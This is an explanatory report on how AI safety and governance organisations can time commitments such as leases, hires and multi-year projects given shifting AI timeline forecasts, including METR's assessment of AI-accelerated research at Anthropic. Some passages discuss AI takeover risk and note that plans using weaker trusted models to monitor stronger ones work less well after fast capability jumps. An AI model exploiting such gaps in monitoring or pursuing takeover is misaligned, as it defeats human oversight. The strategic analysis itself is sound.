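# How AI safety and governance organisations can plan commitments under uncertain AI timelines

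## The commitments organisations make, and what an AI timeline is

AI safety organisations look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. AI governance organisations work on the laws, agreements and institutions that govern how companies and governments build and use such systems. Like other research institutes and charities, both rent offices, employ people, start projects that run for years and keep some money in the bank. Much of their work has to produce results before AI becomes capable enough to change civilisation, but nobody knows when that will be. Credible forecasts range from next year to many decades away. A lease, a permanent post or a four-year project can easily continue after the forecast it was based on is out of date.

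Forecasts can change soon after an organisation makes a commitment based on them. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group, the AI Futures Project, had hardly changed its forecasts. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. An institute that had signed a five-year lease in August based on the earlier forecasts would still have had more than four and a half years of rent to pay.

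A commitment here is a decision that ties up future money or staff and cannot be undone without some loss. How much a change in a forecast matters depends on what the organisation has already committed to and what the forecaster meant.

### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation, people reduce the distribution to a single number, such as "a two-year timeline". The note *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) guesses that most speakers mean the median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Others mean the mode, the single most likely year. An 80% interval instead gives a range, from the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived to the date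 by which it has a 90% chance.

For a symmetrical bell curve the mode and the median would coincide. Timelines are lopsided, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late. For concreteness, take an invented distribution (an illustration, not a forecast). Let T be the number of years from the start of 2027 until the milestone, and suppose that the logarithm of T follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the median of T is 7 years. The standard formulas for this shape then give:

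| Summary | Calculation | Years from January 2027 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7 ÷ e | 2.6 | mid-2029 |
| Median | 7 | 7.0 | start of 2034 |
| Mean | 7 × √e | 11.5 | mid-2038 |
| 80% interval | 7 ÷ 3.6 to 7 × 3.6 | 1.9 to 25.2 | end of 2028 to early 2052 |

Someone who holds this one view could honestly answer "2029", "2034" or "2038" when asked for a date. The most likely year is 2029, but its probability is only about 9%, and the milestone has a 16% chance of arriving by the peak of the curve. A director who treats that peak as a deadline will therefore be planning for too early a date about five times in six. A director who plans for the median instead will be unprepared if the milestone arrives sooner, which is as likely as not.

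The mean is the least useful of the three because, as *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* explains, the average waiting time is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives. In the example, moving 5% of the probability to "never" makes the median about half a year later, moves the upper end of the 80% interval from 2052 to 2062, and leaves no finite mean.

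Mixing up these summaries has already misled newspaper readers. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress named after what was then the group's most likely year, and later released a new forecasting model. Several newspapers then reported a delay. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared the old mode with either a new median or the model's output with every parameter set to its median value, which can differ from the median of the model's simulations. The forecasters' medians had moved later, but part of the reported delay came from the change of statistic.

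A date also means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the arrival of an AI with particular abilities from its effects on the physical world, and both from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It can also matter which ability a forecast refers to. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, good enough that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They give only a 35% to 65% chance that an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

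Which milestone an organisation should watch depends on the decision it is making. Someone about to hire six programmers has good reason to care about what Lifland and colleagues call an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such an AI could change which people are worth hiring long before it makes a treaty proposal obsolete. For most plans, though, the milestone that matters is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford, treats this point as the deadline for alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. He also thinks that a superintelligent system might need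 anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to become as competent as a senior professional. If so, even an accurate forecast of raw ability could be a poor guide to when an institute's work stops being useful.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A life insurer does not know when a given customer will die, but it has mortality tables, and its actuaries agree on how to read them. This is risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are settled. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term "deep uncertainty" where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects the main forces at work, the probabilities, and the value of the possible outcomes. All three are unknown or disputed for AI timelines.

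The same data can produce very different dates depending on the model of AI progress used. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from how much AI has already sped up AI research, and some of their methods also allow each gain to hasten the next. According to Wiblin's summary, Ord finds such an explosion credible but unlikely, because rising complexity might cause progress to level off even if AI could do all of the human researchers' work.

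The probabilities differ just as much. *AI Timelines* (2023) set out the views of Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, each of whom had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely were 13, 4 and 40 years, respectively. A project that needs six years to produce its first result would more likely than not come too late on Kokotajlo's median, but in time on the other two.

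Board members who agree on everything else can still disagree about values. One trustee may care most about reducing the danger in a world where AI comes soon and nobody is prepared. Another may think a strong research field in 2040 is worth more. No new evidence about chips or benchmarks would settle their disagreement.

Averaging the forecasts is better than picking a favourite. An organisation can give each of the three forecasters a third of the weight and calculate expected values from the resulting distribution. But the dispute is then about the weights. If the choice between two projects flips when Erdil's share rises from a third to a half, the calculation has shown where the board disagrees without resolving it. Deep uncertainty also doesn't justify believing whatever is convenient. Among the common errors Ord describes, Wiblin lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry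 on as usual.

### Four kinds of commitment

Commitments can be compared mainly by their lead time and exit cost. Lead time is the time between starting a piece of work and its first useful result. Exit cost is what an organisation still has to pay after it decides to end a commitment. It excludes money already spent, which is gone whether the organisation stops or continues.

| Commitment | Lead time | Exit cost | When it pays off |
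|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Months to recruit and train; years to build senior expertise | Notice and severance for a permanent post; little once a fixed contract has run out | Soon, if the recruit can start on urgent work; later, if the job is to build expertise |
| Multi-year project | Often years | Notice to project staff and payments promised to partners | If transformative AI comes after the first useful result |
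| Lease | Weeks or months to move in | The remaining rent, less whatever a subtenant pays | If the organisation goes on needing the space for most of the term |
| Reserve | None | None | Whenever income fails or an urgent chance appears, early or late |

Hiring is the most flexible of the four commitments, because the same person can change tasks when the forecast changes. A researcher hired to write a textbook can brief a parliamentary committee next month. An employer who offers a permanent post bears the risk that the forecast will change. A two-year contract shifts much of that risk to the employee, who may ask for more pay or go elsewhere.

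When a project produces useful results matters more than how long it runs. Suppose a project yields nothing until its last day, and its findings are worthless once transformative AI exists. On the invented distribution above, a four-year project like this would lose 29% of its expected value and a five-year project 37%. Wiblin reports a similar range from Ord, who thinks a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50%. A project of the same length that publishes something useful every six months loses much less.

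A lease has almost no lead time but can have the highest exit cost of any commitment. Its value depends on staff using the space, so a board that signs one is betting on the organisation's future size.

A reserve fits the definition of a commitment only loosely, since the organisation can spend it at any time. The policy of holding money back is what binds the organisation. By following it, the organisation forgoes work it could have funded now, and that loss is greatest if transformative AI arrives while the money is still unspent.

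### An example institute

Imagine an institute with 20 staff. It spends $5 million a year, which comes to $250,000 a head with rent and overheads included, and it holds $5 million in reserve. Runway is how long an organisation can keep operating on its reserves at its current rate of net spending, meaning spending less income. If every grant stopped, this institute's runway would be 12 months. In January 2027 its board has to decide on:

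- six new posts, either permanent or on two-year contracts, which at the average cost per head would add $1.5 million a year
- a four-year project at $1 million a year
- a five-year lease at $600,000 a year
- the size of the reserve

If the board approves everything and each new cost adds to present spending, annual spending rises to $8.1 million, and the runway without income falls from 12 months to a little over seven. Even without new salaries, the project and the lease together cost $7 million over their full terms, which is more than the reserve.

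The board considers three possible worlds. In the early world, transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028, in the middle world in 2033, and in the late world in 2045. Its members disagree about how likely each one is, but they agree that none is absurd.

In the early world, two-year contracts that began in January 2027 expire at the end of 2028 and leave nothing to pay. The four-year project is at best half finished when transformative AI arrives, and the lease has at least three years left. If the institute no longer wants the office, it still owes $1.8 million, less any income from a subtenant. In the middle world, the project and the lease both end before transformative AI arrives, and the board worries about whether the institute built enough in the meantime.

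The institute has three plans to choose from. Under the short plan, all work produces results within 18 months, by the middle of 2028. Under the long plan, all work builds capacity over ten years by training researchers, founding a field and earning the trust of officials. The mixed plan includes some of each and sets dates in advance at which the institute can stop. Two-year contracts and no new lease suit the short plan, while permanent posts, the four-year project and the lease suit the long one.

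The long plan matures in 2037, in time for the late world only, although a half-built field may still be worth something in 2033. The short plan delivers in all three worlds but leaves a great deal undone in the late one. The institute could complete a dozen rounds of 18-month work before 2045 and still lack the expertise and standing that take a decade to acquire. This kind of shortfall, called regret, is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. A robust plan does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best plan for any of them.

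An organisation can favour one timeline over another because it is more probable or because the organisation has more leverage in it, meaning that a given effort would improve the outcome more if that timeline turned out to be true. Leverage may be greater in a less likely timeline. A board could think an early timeline improbable and still assign most of its staff to it, because few others are prepared for it.

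Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes there will be time after 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. The long plan fails this test, and the short plan passes only if the institute can renew itself when the 18 months are up. It is less clear that every organisation has to pass the test alone. Wiblin reports Ord's view that the safety community as a whole should cover each plausible timeframe while individuals specialise. An institute committed entirely to the long plan could then be a sensible part of a balanced field, but only if somebody else is preparing for short timelines.

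Organisations can use three methods to make such choices without first agreeing on a forecast. In robust decision making, analysts run each plan through many simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it until it does acceptably in most of those futures. In scenario planning, staff describe a few contrasting futures in detail and work out what they would do in each. In real-options analysis, analysts estimate the value of being free to expand, delay, change or abandon a commitment later.

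## How far and how often timeline forecasts have moved

An organisation would not need such methods if a good forecast stayed reliable for the length of a lease. For years, members of the AI Futures Project have dated their forecasts and explained most of the changes, so their record gives some idea of how long a forecast stays usable. The evidence is observational and comes from a handful of people who share a model. None of the milestones they forecast has arrived yet, so the record can show how often they changed their forecasts but not whether the changes were justified.

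### Revisions since *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since 2022, and was still 2027 when he began drafting the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Alexander and colleagues. It had moved to 2028 by the time they published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports the same one-year shift in his median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The team kept the scenario set in 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying.

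The group's medians moved later through the rest of 2025, then moved earlier again. The table lists AGI separately from the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
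| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of these changes came from new evidence about AI and some from forecasters revising their own models and assumptions. Lifland attributed his move to 2033 to corrections in the group's model and to evidence that AI tools had been slowing programmers down. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. New models had done well on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The forecasters shortened their estimate of its doubling time from five and a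 half months to about four. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4 = 6.3), out of a revision of more than a year.

In August, Lifland and colleagues described their forecasts as little changed, though the forecast date for the Automated Coder was now about half a year sooner. Until then, some of them had allowed for governments slowing AI down and others had not. From August, they all assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so part of the difference between the April and August forecasts may come from the new assumption.

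The revision of 10 November was much larger, moving Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher from about the end of 2028 into 2027. Since early 2025 he has changed at least one published median roughly once a quarter, partly because the group now aims to publish quarterly. Almost all of an institute's commitments would last longer than the time between two updates.

### How earlier forecasts have scored

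Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but people have scored forecasts of intermediate steps. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. They expressed the results as a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Their estimate of the overall pace was about 0.65 in February 2026. With more data, it rose to about 0.75 by July, and in August the group gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

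Dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace of progress gives a revised date. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full coding automation around the beginning of 2027, 21 months later. At a pace of 0.65, the 21 months become 32, and the date moves to the end of 2027. At 0.75, they become 28, and the date moves to the summer of 2027. However, a single pace figure covers measures that progressed at very different rates. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%.

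Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

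| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

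The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

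Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own. The measures are also far from independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend would raise them all. Still, people who had watched AI for years also underestimated its progress over much shorter periods. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from five to 66 hours.

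Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI capabilities have advanced faster than almost anyone expected, but the economic effects have not yet outpaced forecasts. An institute waiting for transformative AI needs to know about both, and benchmark scores measure only capabilities.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

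The November revision came mainly from an investigation at Anthropic by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

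METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, so AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Lifland and colleagues use this figure. In August, even the fastest of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 figure also put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although overall progress had been behind it.

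Doubling the rate of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on methods that make better use of that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up must come from better methods, which have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times the labour. Later discoveries are also harder to make, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

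The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it appears. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the question framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys.

The main estimate has its own weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted more than half of what its visitors found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Even people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret much of it in several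 ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that ability jumped once and the pace of progress didn't change lastingly. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI.

The acceleration also seems to have begun before the forecasters knew about it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.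 If so, the AI Futures Project's August forecast was already out of date when it was published, and no outside organisation could have known.

### Do the revisions make a lease unsafe?

A median is only part of a forecast, so its movement alone does not show that forecasts are too unstable to justify five-year commitments. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AGI peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Every AGI median he has published since *AI 2027* falls inside that interval. Toby Ord's distribution is even broader, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He takes this kind of width as a reason to prepare for several dates at once.

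Forecasters who share a model can differ as much about the width of their forecast range as about their central estimate. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A revision of a year or two would be a large fraction of Kokotajlo's interval but a very small fraction of Lifland's.

A forecast revision matters for a lease when it moves the forecast across the date the lease ends. The example institute's lease would run to the end of 2031. All of Kokotajlo's AGI medians in the table fall before that date, so a board that trusted him would have reached the same decision each time. Lifland's median fell before it in April 2025 and after it from July 2025 until at least April 2026, and the November forecasts very probably moved it back before the end of 2031. A board that trusted Lifland's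 median would have changed its mind twice, even though its need for office space had not changed.

The institute can also estimate the effect of a revised forecast in dollars. In the early world, the lease leaves it with $1.8 million of unwanted rent. If the November news raised the board's probability for that world from 20% to 50% (both figures are invented), the expected waste would rise from $360,000 to $900,000. The $540,000 increase is a little under six weeks of the institute's present spending. That may justify paying for a shorter lease or a break clause, but it hardly shows that the institute should never have considered a lease.

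A wide forecast can still be poorly calibrated. Kokotajlo's distribution for the date of AGI covered decades, yet his model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that METR's figures implied three months later. An organisation that ties its decisions to an intermediate sign, such as how much AI accelerates research, may find forecasts of that sign less reliable than the broad date range suggests.

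### Has the evidence settled on short timelines?

The opposite reading is that the debate has been settled in favour of short timelines, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Most of the errors Todd found underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The analysis dates from April and included none of Anthropic's redacted data.

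The AI Futures Project also reached similar dates by several methods. One assumes that progress continues at its recent rate and gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group then reran its full model, keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, and got a median of February 2027.

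These methods are less independent than their number suggests, because they rely heavily on one company's measurements or its staff's reports. The February 2027 result is also weak because, in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the histories that survive come from the few percent in which AI had sped up research that much by now. The group is therefore extrapolating from unlikely outcomes of a model that had just failed, without having settled why it failed. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May, makes the predictions later again.

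Informed people still disagree after reading the assessment. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also collects other reactions, including many from sceptics. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These are different milestones, so the two men may disagree by more or less than the dates imply.

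Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the November evidence, expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. It still forecast that AI would be speeding up research engineering at the leading companies about twofold in early 2027. METR estimated a doubling of overall progress, which is a much stronger condition than faster engineering, so progress may be outpacing this sceptical forecast too. Even if it is, Anthropic's date could still be wrong.

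The November evidence should therefore raise the probability given to the next two years, and by a lot for anyone who had given them almost none. It is much less useful for deciding how to divide the remaining probability between the 2030s and later. The AI Futures Project's own range for AI that outperforms top experts leaves at least a 35% chance that it arrives after 2027, even if nobody slows down.

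### Slowdowns, deliberate and otherwise

The group's forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown, so an organisation has to account for that possibility itself. The group's highest figure is a 65% chance that this top-expert AI arrives before 2028. If a board sees a 30% chance (an invented number) of a pause or regulation strong enough to delay it past that date, the chance of arrival before 2028 falls to 0.7 × 65%, or about 46%. The group's lowest figure, 35%, falls to about 25%. A board could therefore accept the whole technical case and still think arrival before 2028 less likely than not.

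In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. The AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement alongside its November forecast. Alarming evidence may make such measures more likely, and a forecast could then prove wrong because people believed it. But calls for restraint have so far had little visible effect. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the doubled pace less than two months after Amodei's appeal.

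Regulation could move the date without banning anything. A cap on the computing power used to develop AI would slow both the training of new models and the experiments that lead to better methods. A fall in the value of AI companies could have the same effect by leaving them with less to spend on chips. On Cotra's simple assumption that labour and experimental computing matter equally, halving the computing power available for experiments would cut the rate of discovery by about 29%, with labour unchanged. Slower growth in computing power and staff would also delay the date. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February, progress at 0.65 times the scenario's pace implied a run from coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for the slower growth they expected in training compute and staff, before counting any help from AI, moved it to between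 mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Whether a delay matters to the example institute depends on how long it lasts. A six-month pause in 2027 might leave the institute in the early world, with the same lease and the same half-finished project. Reaching the middle world of 2033 would take a delay of around five years, which probably means an agreement that governments renew and enforce, or a long shortage of money for chips. Reaching the late world of 2045 would take restrictions that outlast several governments, or a technical obstacle that the METR team did not find at Anthropic.

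## Arguments for and against planning around one short forecast

A board that has agreed on a probability for each timeline still has to choose which one to prepare for. The most likely timeline may be the wrong choice, because the board's efforts might make little difference there or other people might do the same work anyway. The usual rule is to multiply the probability of each timeline by how much difference a piece of work would make in it, add up the results for each piece of work, and do the work with the highest total.

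Suppose a team at the example institute can spend the coming year either writing safety procedures that AI companies could adopt at once or training researchers who will become useful around 2031. The procedures are worth 3 units of good in the early world, and we assume for now that they are worth nothing in the other two. The training is worth nothing in the early world and 2 units in the middle or late world. (All these values are invented.) If the early world has probability p, the expected value is 3p for the procedures and 2(1 − p) for the training, so the two are equal when p is 40%. At 20%, training is better, by 1.6 to 0.6. At 45%, the procedures are better, by 1.35 to 1.1, even though the board still thinks the early world is less likely than not.

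In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that people argue far more about p than about the 3 and the 2. He collects the main reasons for thinking that effort matters more in one world or another.

### Where effort has more leverage

The most common argument for concentrating on short timelines is that they are neglected. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, few people will have had the chance to work on its dangers, so each person's work matters more. The near future is also easier to predict. An institute writing procedures for 2028 can assume that companies, methods and governments will be roughly the same as today, while one writing for 2045 has to guess at all three.

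Early AI may also be more dangerous. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. These plans work less well if ability jumps quickly, which is more likely on short timelines. However, today's models learn from human writing and absorb a lot about human values, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them.

Extra work doesn't necessarily help most where the danger is greatest, though. Delaney includes two opposing arguments about how risk should affect which timelines to work on. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely will probably find most of the danger in unusually short timelines, and should focus on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may see a real chance of survival only if AI comes late, and should focus on longer timelines. Both arguments fit a model in which the probability of success follows an S-shaped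 (logistic) curve as effort increases. On such a curve, a little extra effort raises the probability about five times as much when it is 50% as when it is 5% or 95%. Two trustees who agree on when AI is likely to arrive could therefore disagree about which timelines to work on, because one is much more pessimistic about catastrophe than the other.

The case for planning around longer timelines depends largely on growth. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, the community's resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. People would also understand the problem better by then, and junior staff would have become senior. Some work has to happen in sequence however much money is available. For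 example, a researcher has to learn the job before teaching it, and some international agreements depend on earlier ones. Delaney adds that an organisation may do better to wait if it thinks the present US administration is unusually unlikely to listen.

Those who favour short timelines have a good reply, which is to do the urgent work first and the slow work afterwards, if there is still time. For the example institute, this reply is convincing in the late world. If the institute finishes the short plan in the middle of 2028 and only then starts the long one, the long plan matures in 2038, still seven years before 2045. The delay does more harm in the middle world, where the long plan would have run for four and a half years by the start of 2033 instead of six. If the number of trained researchers grows by 25% a year, starting 18 months late leaves about 28% fewer of them at any later date.

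### Forethought's estimates

In the note from Forethought, a research group, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These worlds are close to the institute's three but use a different milestone. MacAskill and Taylor estimate only the leverage, not the probabilities.

For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, Taylor and MacAskill split leverage into two parts: how much the work reduces the risk, and how valuable the future would be if no takeover happened. The second part matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power or a war destroys most of what was saved. Each of them estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities.

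| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
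| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027. Earlier automation makes coups and hasty decisions more likely, but later automation gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence over the outcome, which both researchers count as a serious loss. The published gap between 2035 and 2045 is 55–90%, but Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. Correcting this reduces Taylor's gap from 93% to about 75%.

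The researchers put little weight on the numbers. They present the piece as a rough note, and Taylor calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses". They had expected longer timelines to give the most valuable future, but by the end they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They stand by the more general point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

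Their caution is justified, because nearly all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. If those two rows were the same in both years, the advantage would shrink to about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. MacAskill was particularly unsure about the reflection row. A board with no view on how AI's timing affects moral reflection could reasonably treat the two futures as equally valuable.

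If the 30–50% figure is right, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to have more leverage there, assuming the two worlds are equally likely. That threshold falls to 0.65 to 0.75 points if the 2027 world is twice as likely as the 2035 world, and rises to 2.6 to 3 points if it is half as likely.

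MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately meet the condition, but they doubt that funders do. There are few good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars within a year or two, because new projects need people who have to be trained. With a slower transition, funders might also be able to buy a very large amount of labour from AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers and safely under control. An institute and the foundation that funds it could therefore accept the same forecast and sensibly prepare for different dates.

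Which timelines to plan around also depends on what the institute works on. Some governance work aims to improve a future without an AI takeover, for instance by preventing coups or helping the public reason better. How much this work can achieve depends on how likely that future is, and Forethought expects the chance of avoiding a takeover to rise as timelines lengthen. The note tentatively advises people who do such work to concentrate on timelines of ten years or more.

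### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks most people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are right. Informed experts still disagree, so he thinks plans should take the whole range of credible dates seriously. He still wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against AI arriving soon, when they would be least prepared. He suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and may be betting on an early date.

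Ord's main example is a book. He allows about five years to plan, sell, write and publish it, and for it to influence readers. Earlier in 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book would come too late in those cases, so it keeps about 80% of its value. After writing *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, Ord believed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

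The same calculation works for any project that produces its benefits only at the end. If the chance of AI arriving first is q, the project keeps 1 − q of its value, so it has to be 1/(1 − q) times as good as an alternative that produces them immediately. That means 1.25 times as good at Ord's 20%, twice as good at 50%, and nearly three times as good at 65%. Ord made his estimate before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and a board that has since moved towards short timelines should use a larger discount. Even then, a slow project that is several times better than the alternatives would still be the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

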